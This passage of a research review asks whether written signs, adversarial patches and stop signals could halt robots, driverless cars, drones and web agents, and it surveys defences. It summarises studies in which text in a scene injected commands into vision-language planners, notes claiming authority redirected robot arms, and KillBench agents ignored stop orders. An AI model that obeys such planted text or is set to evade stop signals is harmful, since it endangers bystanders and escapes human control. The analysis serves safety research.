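Each figure is the share of cases in which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The paper's headline success rate is up to 95.5%, but the best average in its detailed results is 92.5%. The signs had less effect on InternVL than its figures suggest, because it often gave the wrong answer with no sign present. In the driving task, the sign raised the rate by only about 18 percentage points.

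Most of these figures describe a model's reply to a still picture. The attack on the drone-landing task also succeeded at the system level, at least in simulation. In a closed-loop test in a flight simulator, a sign drew the drone to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose the safe one.

The sign changed the small vehicle's decision from "stop" to "go", and a bystander would want the opposite. The result is still mildly encouraging. If a model follows a written "go" with an obstacle in plain view, getting it to follow a written "stop" should be easier, because less in the scene contradicts it. The attacks on complete driving agents showed a similar difference between stopping and steering.

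A handwritten sign would work less often than the table suggests. In two of the paper's examples, a person held up a plain sign telling the car to go, and the model correctly kept the car still because people were crossing. In the landing task, well-chosen words in plain colours worked on GPT-4o only 25.5% of the time, compared with 72.8% when the program also adjusted the colours. The wording mattered more than the appearance, but finding good wording required repeated access to the model and knowledge of its standing instructions.

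### The same note on different models

The *CHAI* program tailored its signs to the model it was attacking, so its results don't show that one sign works on every model. Samarakoon and colleagues, at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, tested this more directly by placing twenty printed notes, one at a time, on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables. They photographed the scene and asked three models what the arm should do.

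The notes changed the plan in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. A friendly note with no instruction had no effect. Only two of the twenty notes worked at a meaningful rate on all three models. Another worked every time on Gemini under two of the three operator commands, but never on the other two models.

The paper reports 5,670 trials, but these cover only 567 distinct cases. Each was run ten times on settings that make a model's answers nearly repeatable, so the repeats add little evidence. No arm moved in the trials, and the notes were meant to change where the arm would put things, not to stop it.

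Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, but those that claimed to come from an operator, a control system or a safety procedure worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the operator's command. So claims of authority influenced these models, which had no way to check them.

Qwen seems to have resisted the notes mostly by overlooking them, since its explanations usually didn't mention the notes that failed. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that a more noticeable note might work better. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models for wearable devices such as camera glasses, and a larger Qwen model was among the most susceptible. Larger models in that study were generally easier to misdirect with text in the scene, so greater capability alone may not remove the weakness. The two studies used different tasks, which may explain part of the difference between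 the Qwen models.

Readable words seem to transfer between models better than printed patterns, but far from perfectly. A bystander would have to choose the wording without knowing which model was inside the machine, and most machines on the road today may have no language model that a sign could control.

### Images that make a robot stop moving

Unlike planners, vision-language-action models turn a picture and an instruction directly into movements, such as those of a robot arm. Researchers have found images that make these models do nothing. Like the patterns that mislead detectors, these images contain no readable command, but their effect is closer to an emergency stop.

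In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) made faint digital changes to camera pictures and counted how often a model then issued no movement, whatever its instructions. (This Wang is not the one who led the traffic-sign studies.) The changes stopped movement 76.2% of the time on average across three models, with results ranging from 59.8% to 95.4%. Random noise of the same strength did so at most 8.3% of the time on average. The attack was white-box, and the team tested it only on simulation benchmarks. They point out that inaction tends to last, because a robot that isn't moving keeps receiving almost the same picture.

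A printed version has since worked on a real robot. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) put a printed patch in view of a robot arm that was moving a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stayed still while the patch was there, resumed when they took it away, and stopped again when they put it back.

That supports the first premise, because a printed object changed what a real machine did. But the paper gives no success rate for the real arm. The simulated success rates, from 79.3% to 100%, count every task the robot failed to finish, whatever the reason. One simulated robot failed 23.5% of its tasks with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless picture in view.

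The method works without access to a model's inner workings, but by default it needs about 200,000 outputs from the target model to prepare one patch. A bystander can't collect that many from a stranger's robot. The stop also reset itself as soon as the patch was gone, contrary to what ONR expects of a safety system.

### KillBench, a test of stop signals for web agents

Most of these experiments tried to make a machine do the wrong thing. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) asked whether an outside signal could stop an AI that was already doing something harmful. Their benchmark, KillBench, is the closest published test of the idea behind a written emergency stop. It covers web agents (language models that browse websites, click buttons and fill in forms for a user) and includes no robots.

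KillBench gave agents 550 harmful requests, such as collecting personal details from a website. It placed a stop signal in the text of the second page each agent visited, so every agent that got that far received the signal. The benchmark therefore measures only whether an agent stops once it has read the signal. A robot might never look at a sign, or might be too far away to read it, so the results are an upper bound on how well such a signal would work in practice.

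Some agents refuse a harmful request before they reach the signal. To avoid counting them as failures of the signal, Lee and colleagues use

success rate = *K* / (1 − *R*),

where *K* is the share of all agents that stopped on meeting the signal, before doing any harm, and *R* is the share that had already refused. If 20% refuse at the start and 40% stop at the signal, the success rate is 0.4/0.8, or 50%.

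The comparison covered four kinds of signal. The first was a text found by an automated search that tested many candidates against other models. The second was a direct order written by hand, the third was a legal notice addressed to people and machines, and the fourth was a string of mostly meaningless characters tuned to one small model.

| Signal | Average success | Average success when agents had orders to ignore stop signals | Tasks completed by harmless agents |
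|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | not applicable | 78.66% |
| Text found by automated search | 47.1% | 16.4% | 22.00% |
| Handwritten order | 46.3% | 7.7% | 0.80% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 6.9% | 1.60% |
| Tuned characters | 3.7% | 3.4% | 48.39% |

The best method stopped slightly fewer than half of the agents on average. The highest of its thirteen results was 98.11%, with Grok-4.3 in an agent that also used images, but Lee and colleagues ran each combination of agent and signal only once. Among ordinary text-only agents, the same signal stopped 83% of those using GPT-5.2 and 22% of those using Gemma4.

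The fall to 16.4% matters most for deliberate misuse. These agents had standing instructions to ignore any stop signal they found on a page. A thief who reprograms a delivery robot could give it the same instruction, but a robot that has malfunctioned would probably not have it. A written sign is therefore much more promising against an accident than against an opponent who expects it.

The automated text still stopped 39% of the agents built on a model stripped of its safety training, but the legal notice stopped almost none. Agents seem to obey commands in their surroundings largely because they have a general habit of following instructions, while their response to an appeal to the law seems to depend more on the training that makes a model law-abiding.

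There are two reasons to expect worse results from a physical sign. First, a robot has to notice and read the sign. If it did so half the time, an average success rate of 47% would fall to about 24%. Second, some models respond less to words in a picture than to the same words as text. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) found that injected text was about five times as effective as an image of it on GPT-4o and about twice as effective on Anthropic's Claude. There was little difference on Qwen3-VL and Mistral.

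### Stopping harmless machines too

KillBench also tested selectivity, the fourth premise, by showing the signals to agents doing 250 legitimate tasks. Without a signal, the agents completed 78.66% of the tasks. With the best method, they completed 22.00%, or 72% fewer. Lee and colleagues conclude that this method "stops whatever agent reads it".

They tested the harmless agents only on GPT-5.2, where the same signal stopped 83% of the ordinary malicious agents that hadn't already refused. The two measures differ, since an agent can fail a task without stopping at the signal, but the signal clearly did little to separate harmful agents from harmless ones. If one dangerous robot and nine harmless ones read a sign with the same effects, the sign would have an 83% chance of stopping the dangerous robot and would disrupt about 6.5 of the harmless ones on average.

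The strongest orders were the least selective. The handwritten order was nearly as effective as the automated text against malicious agents, but it left harmless agents completing fewer than one task in a hundred. Lee and colleagues explain that it is only an instruction to stop, which applies equally to every agent that reads it. The automated text is meant to convince the agent that its task is illegitimate, so its effect depends a little more on what the agent is doing. The tuned characters spared the most harmless work, mainly because they had almost no effect on any agent.

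The researchers suggest signals that would apply only to agents carrying out forbidden tasks, but they haven't built one. Such a signal would also have to work on a machine that has misjudged its task. A robot that has mistaken a person for an obstacle may have instructions that don't look forbidden.

A website owner can limit the damage by putting the signal only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments. Similarly, a person in the street could hold a small sign close to one robot. Which machines the sign affected would then depend on where the person stood, as with a laser aimed at one car, and very little on its wording.

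A sign meant for one robot may also affect others if they share a planner. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) simulated a team of household robots whose actions all came from a single request to one language model. Text added to one robot's observations could change the behaviour of teammates that had never received it. Giving each robot a separate request reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The researchers inserted the text directly instead of showing a sign to a camera, so a real sign would probably have less effect. But a bystander can't tell which robots share a planner, or how many others a sign might affect.

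On this evidence, the fourth premise fails for a written signal that relies on its wording. It might hold for a sign shown to one isolated machine, but KillBench can't establish that.

### Whether a machine should obey a stranger

People would want a robot arm to obey a stranger who shouts at it to stop because it is about to crush someone, although security papers usually treat obedience to strangers as a flaw. For the same reason, factories put emergency-stop buttons within workers' reach and don't require proof of identity to press one.

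Whether to obey depends on how much a needless stop costs, compared with ignoring a genuine warning. Let *c* be the cost of a needless stop, *h* the harm from ignoring a genuine request, and *q* the share of requests that are genuine. Stopping is the better policy when *qh* is greater than (1 − *q*)*c*, which means

*q* > *c* / (*c* + *h*).

A stopping rule that suits a slow delivery robot on a pavement could be dangerous for a car on a motorway. If a needless stop by the robot costs £5 in lost time, and ignoring a genuine request to stop causes £50,000 of harm, the robot should stop even if only about one request in 10,000 is genuine. For a car in fast traffic, a needless stop might do as much harm as ignoring a genuine request, in which case the car should stop only if more than half of the requests are genuine.

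The formula also obscures a conflict of interest between the robot's owner, who bears the losses from needless stops, and passers-by, who suffer most of the injuries. An owner who faces daily hoaxes has a good reason to make the robot less obedient than passers-by would like. Some hoaxes would be robberies, in which the owner would lose the whole cargo if the robot stopped.

*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested defences against such abuse. The study simulated a home robot that receives pictures and a written transcript of nearby speech, and inserted short safety warnings from an unknown speaker. With no defence, the five most effective phrases made the robot stop completely in 45% to 84% of trials, depending on which of four models controlled it. The plainest one-word request succeeded in about 10% of trials, though this average includes robots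 with defences. Models from Chinese laboratories responded most strongly to Chinese phrases and the others to English ones, so a bystander might also have to guess the right language.

Telling the models to distrust everything they heard cut complete stops to 12% on average, but all four then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. Of the seven defences, the one that best prevented false stops brought the average down to 9%. Steinberg and Gal found none that reliably separated false warnings from real ones, which is to be expected because a hoax and a real warning can use exactly the same words.

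One defence told the model to act only on registered voices, but the robot still stopped in 58% of trials on average. The model received only a transcript, so it couldn't check who was speaking. Several different warnings also persuaded the models more than one warning repeated, as though separate witnesses had confirmed the danger, even when they all came from one source. Steinberg and Gal recommend checking where a message came from before it reaches the language model, but they didn't test a system that does this. They tested only simulated decisions, so the results don't show how a real robot would behave.

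Burbano and colleagues doubt that checking identities will work everywhere. It suits a household, where the robot can know who lives there, but a car on a public road sometimes has to follow people it has never encountered, such as a road worker directing traffic with a handheld sign. The researchers argue that the machine should instead judge whether an instruction suits its surroundings and task. That would have prevented the small vehicle from obeying a sign and driving into an obstacle. It would help less with a runaway machine, because a planner that has already misjudged its surroundings would also have to judge the request to stop.

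A sensible rule would treat "stop" and "go" differently. A slow machine could stop for almost anyone who asks, provided that stopping is safe there, and ignore a stranger who tells it to proceed into an obstacle. The models in these studies did not follow this rule. They obeyed some harmful commands and missed some genuine warnings, and changing the wording, colour or model could reverse the result. Stopping when a stranger says "stop" is desirable, but at present this behaviour results from a weakness that also lets strangers send the machines forward.

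People could rely on a written "stop" only if its meaning were fixed in advance, so that its effect didn't depend on how persuasive the wording was. The machine would have to recognise the sign at a useful distance without relying on the planner that might have failed, and its operator must not be able to cancel the rule with a line of text. The sign would also have to show which machine it was for. Words on paper can't prove who wrote them, so where hoaxes are harmful the signal would also need authentication, which makers would have to build in.

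## Whether a misled machine comes to a safe stop

The third premise in the argument for relying on attacks is that the changed behaviour brings the machine to a safe state, in which it no longer endangers anyone. A slow robot on a pavement can reach a safe state by stopping almost anywhere, but a drone in the air can't. Whether a stopped car is safe depends on where it stops and what is behind it. A car that brakes for a false sign, a phantom wall or a stranger's written order may come to rest in the fast lane of a motorway.

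### What engineers mean by a safe stop

Engineers call a machine fail-safe if a fault leaves it in a safe state. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose applies them. A fail-operational machine keeps working after a fault, perhaps less well, because it can't reach a safe state immediately. An airliner over an ocean has to keep flying when an engine fails.

Driverless cars need some of both. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the car industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving, uses the term minimal risk condition for "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Other traffic can still hit the stopped car. The car may stop in its path or get out of traffic first. In one of the standard's examples, a car that develops a serious fault on a freeway leaves the active lanes before it stops. In another,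 a car that loses its main electrical supply uses a backup to reach the minimal risk condition. Such a car has to stay fail-operational until it has parked.

If the automated system is too damaged to do even that, a separate function may bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy.

The best place to stop depends on the vehicle and the fault. Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition*, a European glossary entry, suggests the hard shoulder for a motorway car with a minor sensor fault, but an immediate halt for a slow city shuttle with a damaged front lidar. Regulators may leave the choice to manufacturers. According to a UN proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the draft rules set out when a car must reach a minimal risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends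 up. ISO (2024), the international standards body, has published test procedures for only the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

A misled car may never begin its fallback, the move towards a minimal risk condition. Under SAE International's definitions, an automated car begins this fallback after a failure or when it leaves the conditions it was built for. A car that brakes for a phantom wall has detected neither. Its software treats the wall as ordinary traffic, so the car stops in its lane. Nothing triggers a move to the shoulder, and the car can drive on when the wall disappears.

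### A robot, a car, a drone and a humanoid

Halting and losing power have different results in different machines:

| Machine | If it halts with the power on | If it loses power | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot on a pavement | Stands still, perhaps in someone's way | Stays put, if its brakes hold without power | Stopped almost anywhere off the road |
| Car on a motorway | Stands in a live lane | Slows down in its lane, perhaps without lights | Stopped, out of traffic |
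| Multirotor drone | Hovers until the battery runs low | Falls | On the ground with its rotors still |
| Walking humanoid | Has to finish its step and keep balancing | Collapses | Sitting or lying down |

In *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Anderson and Shumailov describe how a food-delivery robot in Berkeley accelerated at Shumailov as he tried to pass it, and kept bumping into him until he stepped off the pavement. A delivery robot is the easy case, because any halt would have ended the encounter. But people who object to these robots can more simply tip them over. That works whatever the robot perceives, so an adversarial pattern seems unnecessary.

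The danger of stopping on a motorway is being hit from behind. A driver at 70 miles an hour who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 117 metres to stop. On a bend or behind a lorry, the driver may not see a stationary car until it is closer than that. In the mirror simulations, a following car hit the one that had stopped for a phantom obstacle.

A multirotor drone has no wings to glide on. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses power at height *h* reaches the ground at a speed of

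*v* = √(2*gh*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. From 20 metres up, that is about 20 metres a second, or 71 kilometres an hour. Anderson and Shumailov mention parachutes as a protection against mechanical failure. A drone that halts with its power on stays overhead, where it can go on filming or can still drop whatever it carries. To make it safe, someone has to get it to land, and the umbrella attack on camera drones drew them towards a person instead.

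A humanoid has to keep correcting its balance even when it stands still. If it freezes in mid-stride with its weight ahead of its feet, it falls. When a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall topples from upright, its top hits the ground at about 25 kilometres an hour. A robot's legs would probably buckle first and soften the fall, but a child next to it could still be badly hurt.

The images that froze robot arms suppressed the movement commands of the model in charge. A humanoid whose balance ran on separate software would probably just stand there, while one that balanced with the same model might collapse. A bystander couldn't tell which kind it was. (Designers of built-in stop controls also have to choose between cutting the power at once and bringing the machine to rest first.)

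### Planners that wait for harmless objects

Researchers have also found ways to make cars stop needlessly without fooling their sensors. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, call this weakness in the car's planner semantic denial of service. A harmless-looking change in the surroundings makes the planner so cautious that the car can't do its job, even though the planner has a correct picture of the road. The weakness is "semantic" because, unlike in an ordinary software crash, the program keeps running and only its decision is wrong. As with written commands, this isn't strictly a physical adversarial attack.

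The team wrote a program that generated road scenes and varied the objects in them. To tell excessive caution from good driving, they defined conditions, based on normal driving customs, under which a planner should keep going. They excluded obstacles directly in the car's path, because a car should stop for those.

Researchers tested three planners from Apollo and Autoware and found nine flaws, with at least one in each planner. Seven could stop a car permanently. An eighth could keep it from reaching its destination, and the ninth could cause an emergency stop.

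Only one of the nine looked like a programming mistake. Three of the others came from wide safety margins around objects or the paths of other vehicles, and five from pessimistic guesses about what other road users would do. A wide margin protects the car if its measurements are slightly off, but on a narrow road the margins can leave no space that the planner counts as free, even though the lane is clear. Similarly, a planner that gives way to anyone who might be about to move can wait for someone who has no intention of moving. If nothing in the scene changes, the car may never set off.

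Wan and colleagues argue that companies have strong reasons to accept this. A fatal crash can bring lawsuits and shut down a business, whereas a needless wait usually lasts a few minutes. The eight flaws are hard to fix because smaller margins might cause the crashes that the large ones prevent. The researchers suggest shrinking the margins when the car is moving slowly, but they didn't implement this.

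These results came mostly from simulation. In one test on recorded data from a real car, the planner chose to stop in every frame, but a person was driving and the car did not act on the decision. The team also had the planners' source code, and with it their program found each flaw in under a minute on average, while a general-purpose testing program found none of them in 24 hours. A bystander without the code seems unlikely to find such a weakness by guesswork.

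### Traffic cones in San Francisco

In 2023, an anonymous protest group called Safe Street Rebel immobilized driverless cars in San Francisco without any code, by putting traffic cones on them. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* attributed dozens of incidents to the group over a few months. In the incident it described, the car's lights began to flash and it stayed where it was. The group expected each car to remain there until someone came to remove the cone.

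Cruise and Waymo, which ran most of the driverless cars in the city, didn't explain why this worked. Ziwen Wan, who led the planner study, told the reporter that excessive caution partly explained such behaviour, although he hadn't examined either company's software.

The cone comes closer than any laboratory result to an emergency control that anybody could use. It needed no special pattern, it affected only the car that carried it, and its effect didn't wear off. But nobody published a count of failed attempts. A protester also had to run up to the car and touch it, which is impossible with a fast car and unwise with one that is behaving erratically. The protesters chose their moment and checked that the car was empty, but someone in an emergency can't wait for a better moment or an empty car.

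Other signals to stop worked less well on the same fleets. San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 times in six months that driverless cars interfered with rescue work. Some cars had driven through yellow emergency tape, which is a much clearer signal to stay out than a cone on a bonnet.

### Two fleets that stopped without an attacker

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests came in at once that answers were late, and some cars waited in the road. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that driverless cars generally stop and request help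 when they are unsure. He blamed how Waymo had managed its operation, not the cars' software.

Waymo counted 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, according to The Voice of San Francisco's coverage of a March 2026 hearing on the blackout. Just over 800 cars had entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reported that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. City staff called its emergency line 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

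The stalled cars seem to have done little harm to the people next to them, but they endangered people elsewhere. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reported that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. At least 63 times, someone had to come and move a car manually. Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, according to Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law.

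Anderson and Shumailov warned that an adversary might block a country's streets with immobilized robotaxis in a time of tension. A bystander who stops one car in an emergency would rarely cause trouble on that scale. The risk grows if the method is easy and works on a whole fleet, because then anyone can stop hundreds of cars.

The blackout also shows that making a car uncertain is an unreliable way to stop it. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out that day, so a dead light would probably not have stopped any given car.

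On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported that the suspected failure had triggered safety stops, so the cars may have stopped as Baidu intended. Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune* that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours. According to The Republic, others were afraid to get out because their taxi had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

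There were minor collisions, but police reported no injuries. With no injuries in about 100 stops, the 95% upper bound on the chance of an injury is 3% per stop. That bound is too low because it assumes the stops were independent, and they all happened on one evening in one city. The risk would presumably have been higher in heavier traffic or fog.

Cars that lost power didn't stop any more safely. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge in San Francisco and blocked traffic, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. A car can also stop somewhere it must not stay. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* describes a car that was stranded at a rail crossing in November 2026 and reversed through the lowered barrier to get clear. No train hit it. A control that held the car still, as the cones did, would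 have kept it on the tracks.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

The Wuhan passengers would have been safer if their taxis had pulled over instead of stopping in traffic. But pulling over requires more driving, which a car that misjudges its surroundings may do badly.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped, then moved off again. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over with the woman still underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet (six metres), according to a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator.

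The engineering firm Exponent investigated the causes, and the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2024) summarised its findings. Most of the woman's body was out of view of the sensor that detects objects, and the car failed to locate her. Exponent concluded that the car could have made an emergency stop in place.

No one had attacked the Cruise car. It had already stopped, and its second movement was a safety feature that is appropriate after many collisions. That movement became the most harmful part of the accident because the car's software had wrongly identified what happened. A physical adversarial attack causes this kind of mistake on purpose. Someone who uses one to stop a car is relying on the car to select a safe manoeuvre while some of its information about its surroundings is false.

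Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and changed it so that a car in the same situation would stay still. It had estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare in ordinary driving, but people are most likely to want a car stopped when someone is in front of it or under it, which is when pulling over is most dangerous.

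Anderson and Shumailov note that some countries already require a simpler fallback, in which a confused car slows to a stop without changing lane. A car that followed this rule would not have pulled over with the pedestrian underneath, but on the Wuhan ring road it would have stopped in the middle lane.

### Caution that the maker can turn down

A defender of emergency attacks could reply that this matters less than it seems, because driverless cars are designed to stop when unsure. A confused car would tend to stop, and on a city street a stopped car is usually less dangerous than one that keeps going.

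The reply is right about many city streets, but events in 2026 show that it doesn't hold as a general rule about driverless cars. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, after repeated incidents in construction zones, California took the company's cars off freeways and Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides across the country (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). That same month, one of its cars in San Francisco tried to get around police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, despite how strong a signal that was (Woodard, 2026, *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*).

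Waymo's cars have made both kinds of error in floods. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that an earlier recall in 2026 addressed a flaw that let the cars drive through flooded roads. In November, several Waymo cars stalled in traffic on flooded streets in San Francisco, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). It is unclear whether the fix for the first problem was related to the second.

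When a car does stop out of caution, its maker has decided how cautious it should be and can change that decision overnight. After the blackout, Waymo wrote that it had set up its confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" and was now updating the whole fleet to cross dark junctions "more decisively". The change should help ambulances, but it also removes one of the situations in which the cars used to wait. A company could remove the cones' effect in the same way. City officials who want fewer stalled cars press makers for less caution, while regulators who want fewer cars in construction zones press for more, so nobody outside the company can predict how cautious next month's software will be.

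A planner's safety margin is a number in its software, so an owner who controls the software and wants the machine to keep going can reduce it. A military drone might have had little of a civilian machine's caution to begin with. An owner can also order a machine to ignore stop signals, as in the KillBench tests of web agents.

Caution is therefore most useful against accidents, when nobody has tried to remove it. But a lack of caution may itself have caused the accident, as with the cars that drove into closed construction zones.

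## Defences, and how long a weakness lasts

A company can make its cars less cautious by changing a number in the planner. A flaw in perception is harder to repair, because it lies somewhere among the millions of numbers a detector has learned from examples, and nobody can identify the faulty ones. This gives some hope for the last of the five premises, that an attack still works after the makers learn of it. But a maker can remove a flaw without understanding it, by retraining the detector, erasing suspicious parts of the picture, or comparing one camera frame with other frames and other sensors.

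As with the consistency checks on drones, a defence that experts can beat may still stop a bystander's year-old printed sheet from working as an emergency control.

### Training a detector on attacks

In adversarial training, a program keeps altering the training pictures to make the detector fail, and the detector learns to give the right answer anyway. Training looks for the

minimum over *θ* of the average of [maximum over *δ* of *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*)],

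where *x* is a picture, *y* the correct answer, *δ* the alteration, *θ* the numbers the detector learns, and *L* the size of its error. The maximum is the attack and the minimum is the learning. This is slow, because the program needs a new attack for every picture at every step.

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reuses calculations so that adversarial training takes about as much computation as ordinary training. Its method combines small, visible patches with faint changes across the whole picture. The researchers then attacked the retrained detector with full knowledge of how it worked, and measured its average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed and false detections. The training raised the score from 37.3 to 77.6 when people in the pictures carried adversarial patches, and from 0.2 to 60.2 when they wore adversarial clothing. On ordinary pictures, the score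 fell only from 96.2 to 95.4.

The protection varies by attack and detector. Against the clothing, training on patches alone scored only 1.6, and the full method scored only 16.8 on a newer detector design. Most of the tests were digital, although the retrained detector also found people in most frames of four real videos of such clothing.

Patterns designed on other detectors lost almost all their effect on the retrained one. This side result matters more for an emergency control, because a sheet that a bystander carries would have been designed on another detector.

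### Finding a patch and erasing it

Many defences clean the image before it reaches the detector and leave the detector unchanged. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences, most of this type, using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. The average score for detecting people was 30.7 without a defence and 76.5 with NutNet, the best defence.

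NutNet needed about 70 milliseconds per image on the researchers' equipment, while a camera running at 30 frames a second produces an image every 33 milliseconds. PAD, another defence, scored almost as well but took about 30 seconds per image, in which time a car at 30 miles an hour would travel about 400 metres. PAD also did worse with printed patches than with digital ones, because it tended to mistake people for patches and erase them from the image.

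Small machines can use filters that need less computation. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that divides a picture into small squares, looks for squares with unusual statistics, and removes much of their detail. It runs on a device's ordinary processor while the graphics chip handles detection, and it recovered up to 77% of a model's accuracy under a strong attack. *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection* (Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud, 2024) describes a filter for drones that fills in the covered parts of vehicles. It reduced the attacks' success by about 30% on average and added only about 4% to the processing. The filter was trained without adversarial patches, so it wouldn't need updating for each new pattern.

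Filters that flag unusual regions work less well against patches that look natural. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, natural-looking patches fooled detectors less often, but most of the defences hardly helped against them. The false traffic signs that Ma and colleagues disguised as logos and street art might get past a filter for the same reason, though the benchmark didn't include them.

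Makers can also retrain a filter on examples of new attacks. Retraining on a larger collection of patches improved three defences by about 15 points on average. Against one clothing pattern outside the collection, the score with the SAC defence rose from 4.2 to 71.3, but the score with the AD-YOLO defence rose only from 18.3 to 22.4. Publishing an attack therefore gives makers examples for retraining, which sometimes also improves protection against attacks not included in the examples.

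### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Those benchmark scores mostly come from attacks designed to fool the detector, with no attempt to get past the defence as well. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of both. Five of the defences also appear in the adaptive tests by Li and colleagues, which makes a rough comparison possible:

| Defence | Score when the attack ignored the defence | Score when the attack adapted to it |
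|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 37.3 |
| LGS | 80.6 | 24.1 |
| AD-YOLO | 72.8 | 39.0 |
| NAPGuard | 85.8 | 47.0 |
| SAC | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| Jedi | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| PBCAT | not tested | 77.6 |

The middle column comes from the benchmark and the right-hand column from the adaptive study. Both used the detector Faster R-CNN, but their attacks differed, so only large differences between the columns mean much.

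LGS smooths parts of the picture that contain sharp detail, and against an adaptive attack it was worse than no defence. Jedi did much better. Zheng and colleagues say Jedi looks for a property that patches need in order to work, so an attacker who removes the property also weakens the attack. But none of the ten defences that relied on filters or similar additions scored above 6.0 against adversarial clothing.

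PAD was relatively robust in the benchmark's own adaptive tests, partly because its complexity makes an attack on it hard to calculate. That is a weak reason for confidence, since somebody may find an easier way to calculate one. Similarly, an adapted version of the umbrella attack on drones almost completely defeated one consistency check.

The middle column is more relevant to a bystander with last year's pattern, and every defence helped in that column. But these tests mainly cover hiding attacks, so they provide little evidence about the appearing attacks that a bystander would need.

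### What a certificate guarantees

Because adaptive attacks keep breaking defences, some researchers look for defences whose robustness can be proved mathematically. The best-known such method for patches, *PatchCleanser* (2021), works with any image classifier. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied it to road signs.

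The defence hides part of the picture behind a square mask and runs the classifier on the rest. The 36 mask positions overlap so that, wherever a patch of the permitted size sits, at least one mask covers it completely. The defence also tries the masks in pairs. If a mask can pair with itself, there are 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 combinations. The defence certifies a clean picture if the classifier labels it correctly under all 666.

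Suppose somebody adds a patch to that picture. One of the masks covers the patch completely, so the masked picture is identical to the clean picture behind the same mask. The classifier therefore gives the right label, whichever second mask the defence adds. A wrong label can't pass this test, because one of the second masks will cover the patch and restore the right label. The defence chooses its answer by this test, so it always returns the right label.

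For a certified picture, no single square patch covering up to 2.4% of the image can change the defended classifier's answer, whatever is printed on the patch and wherever it sits. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to pictures with several labels, notes that the guarantee holds only if the masks cover every possible patch position. The guarantee does not cover a larger patch, two patches, or a poster over the whole sign. It also does not cover a false sign on an empty road, because it applies only to the label of a sign that is already in the picture.

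With normal training, the method certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the test signs. A mask over the middle of a speed limit sign hides the digits, and without them a 30 looks like an 80. Saxena and colleagues retrained the classifiers on masked pictures, which raised the share to between 53.5% and 60.0%. The remaining signs have no guarantee, though they aren't necessarily vulnerable.

The better of the two retrained classifiers labelled 97.9% of clean signs correctly without the defence and 93.7% with it. An unprotected car would run the classifier once per picture, but certifying a picture takes 666 runs. The team used only digital patches and trained each version once.

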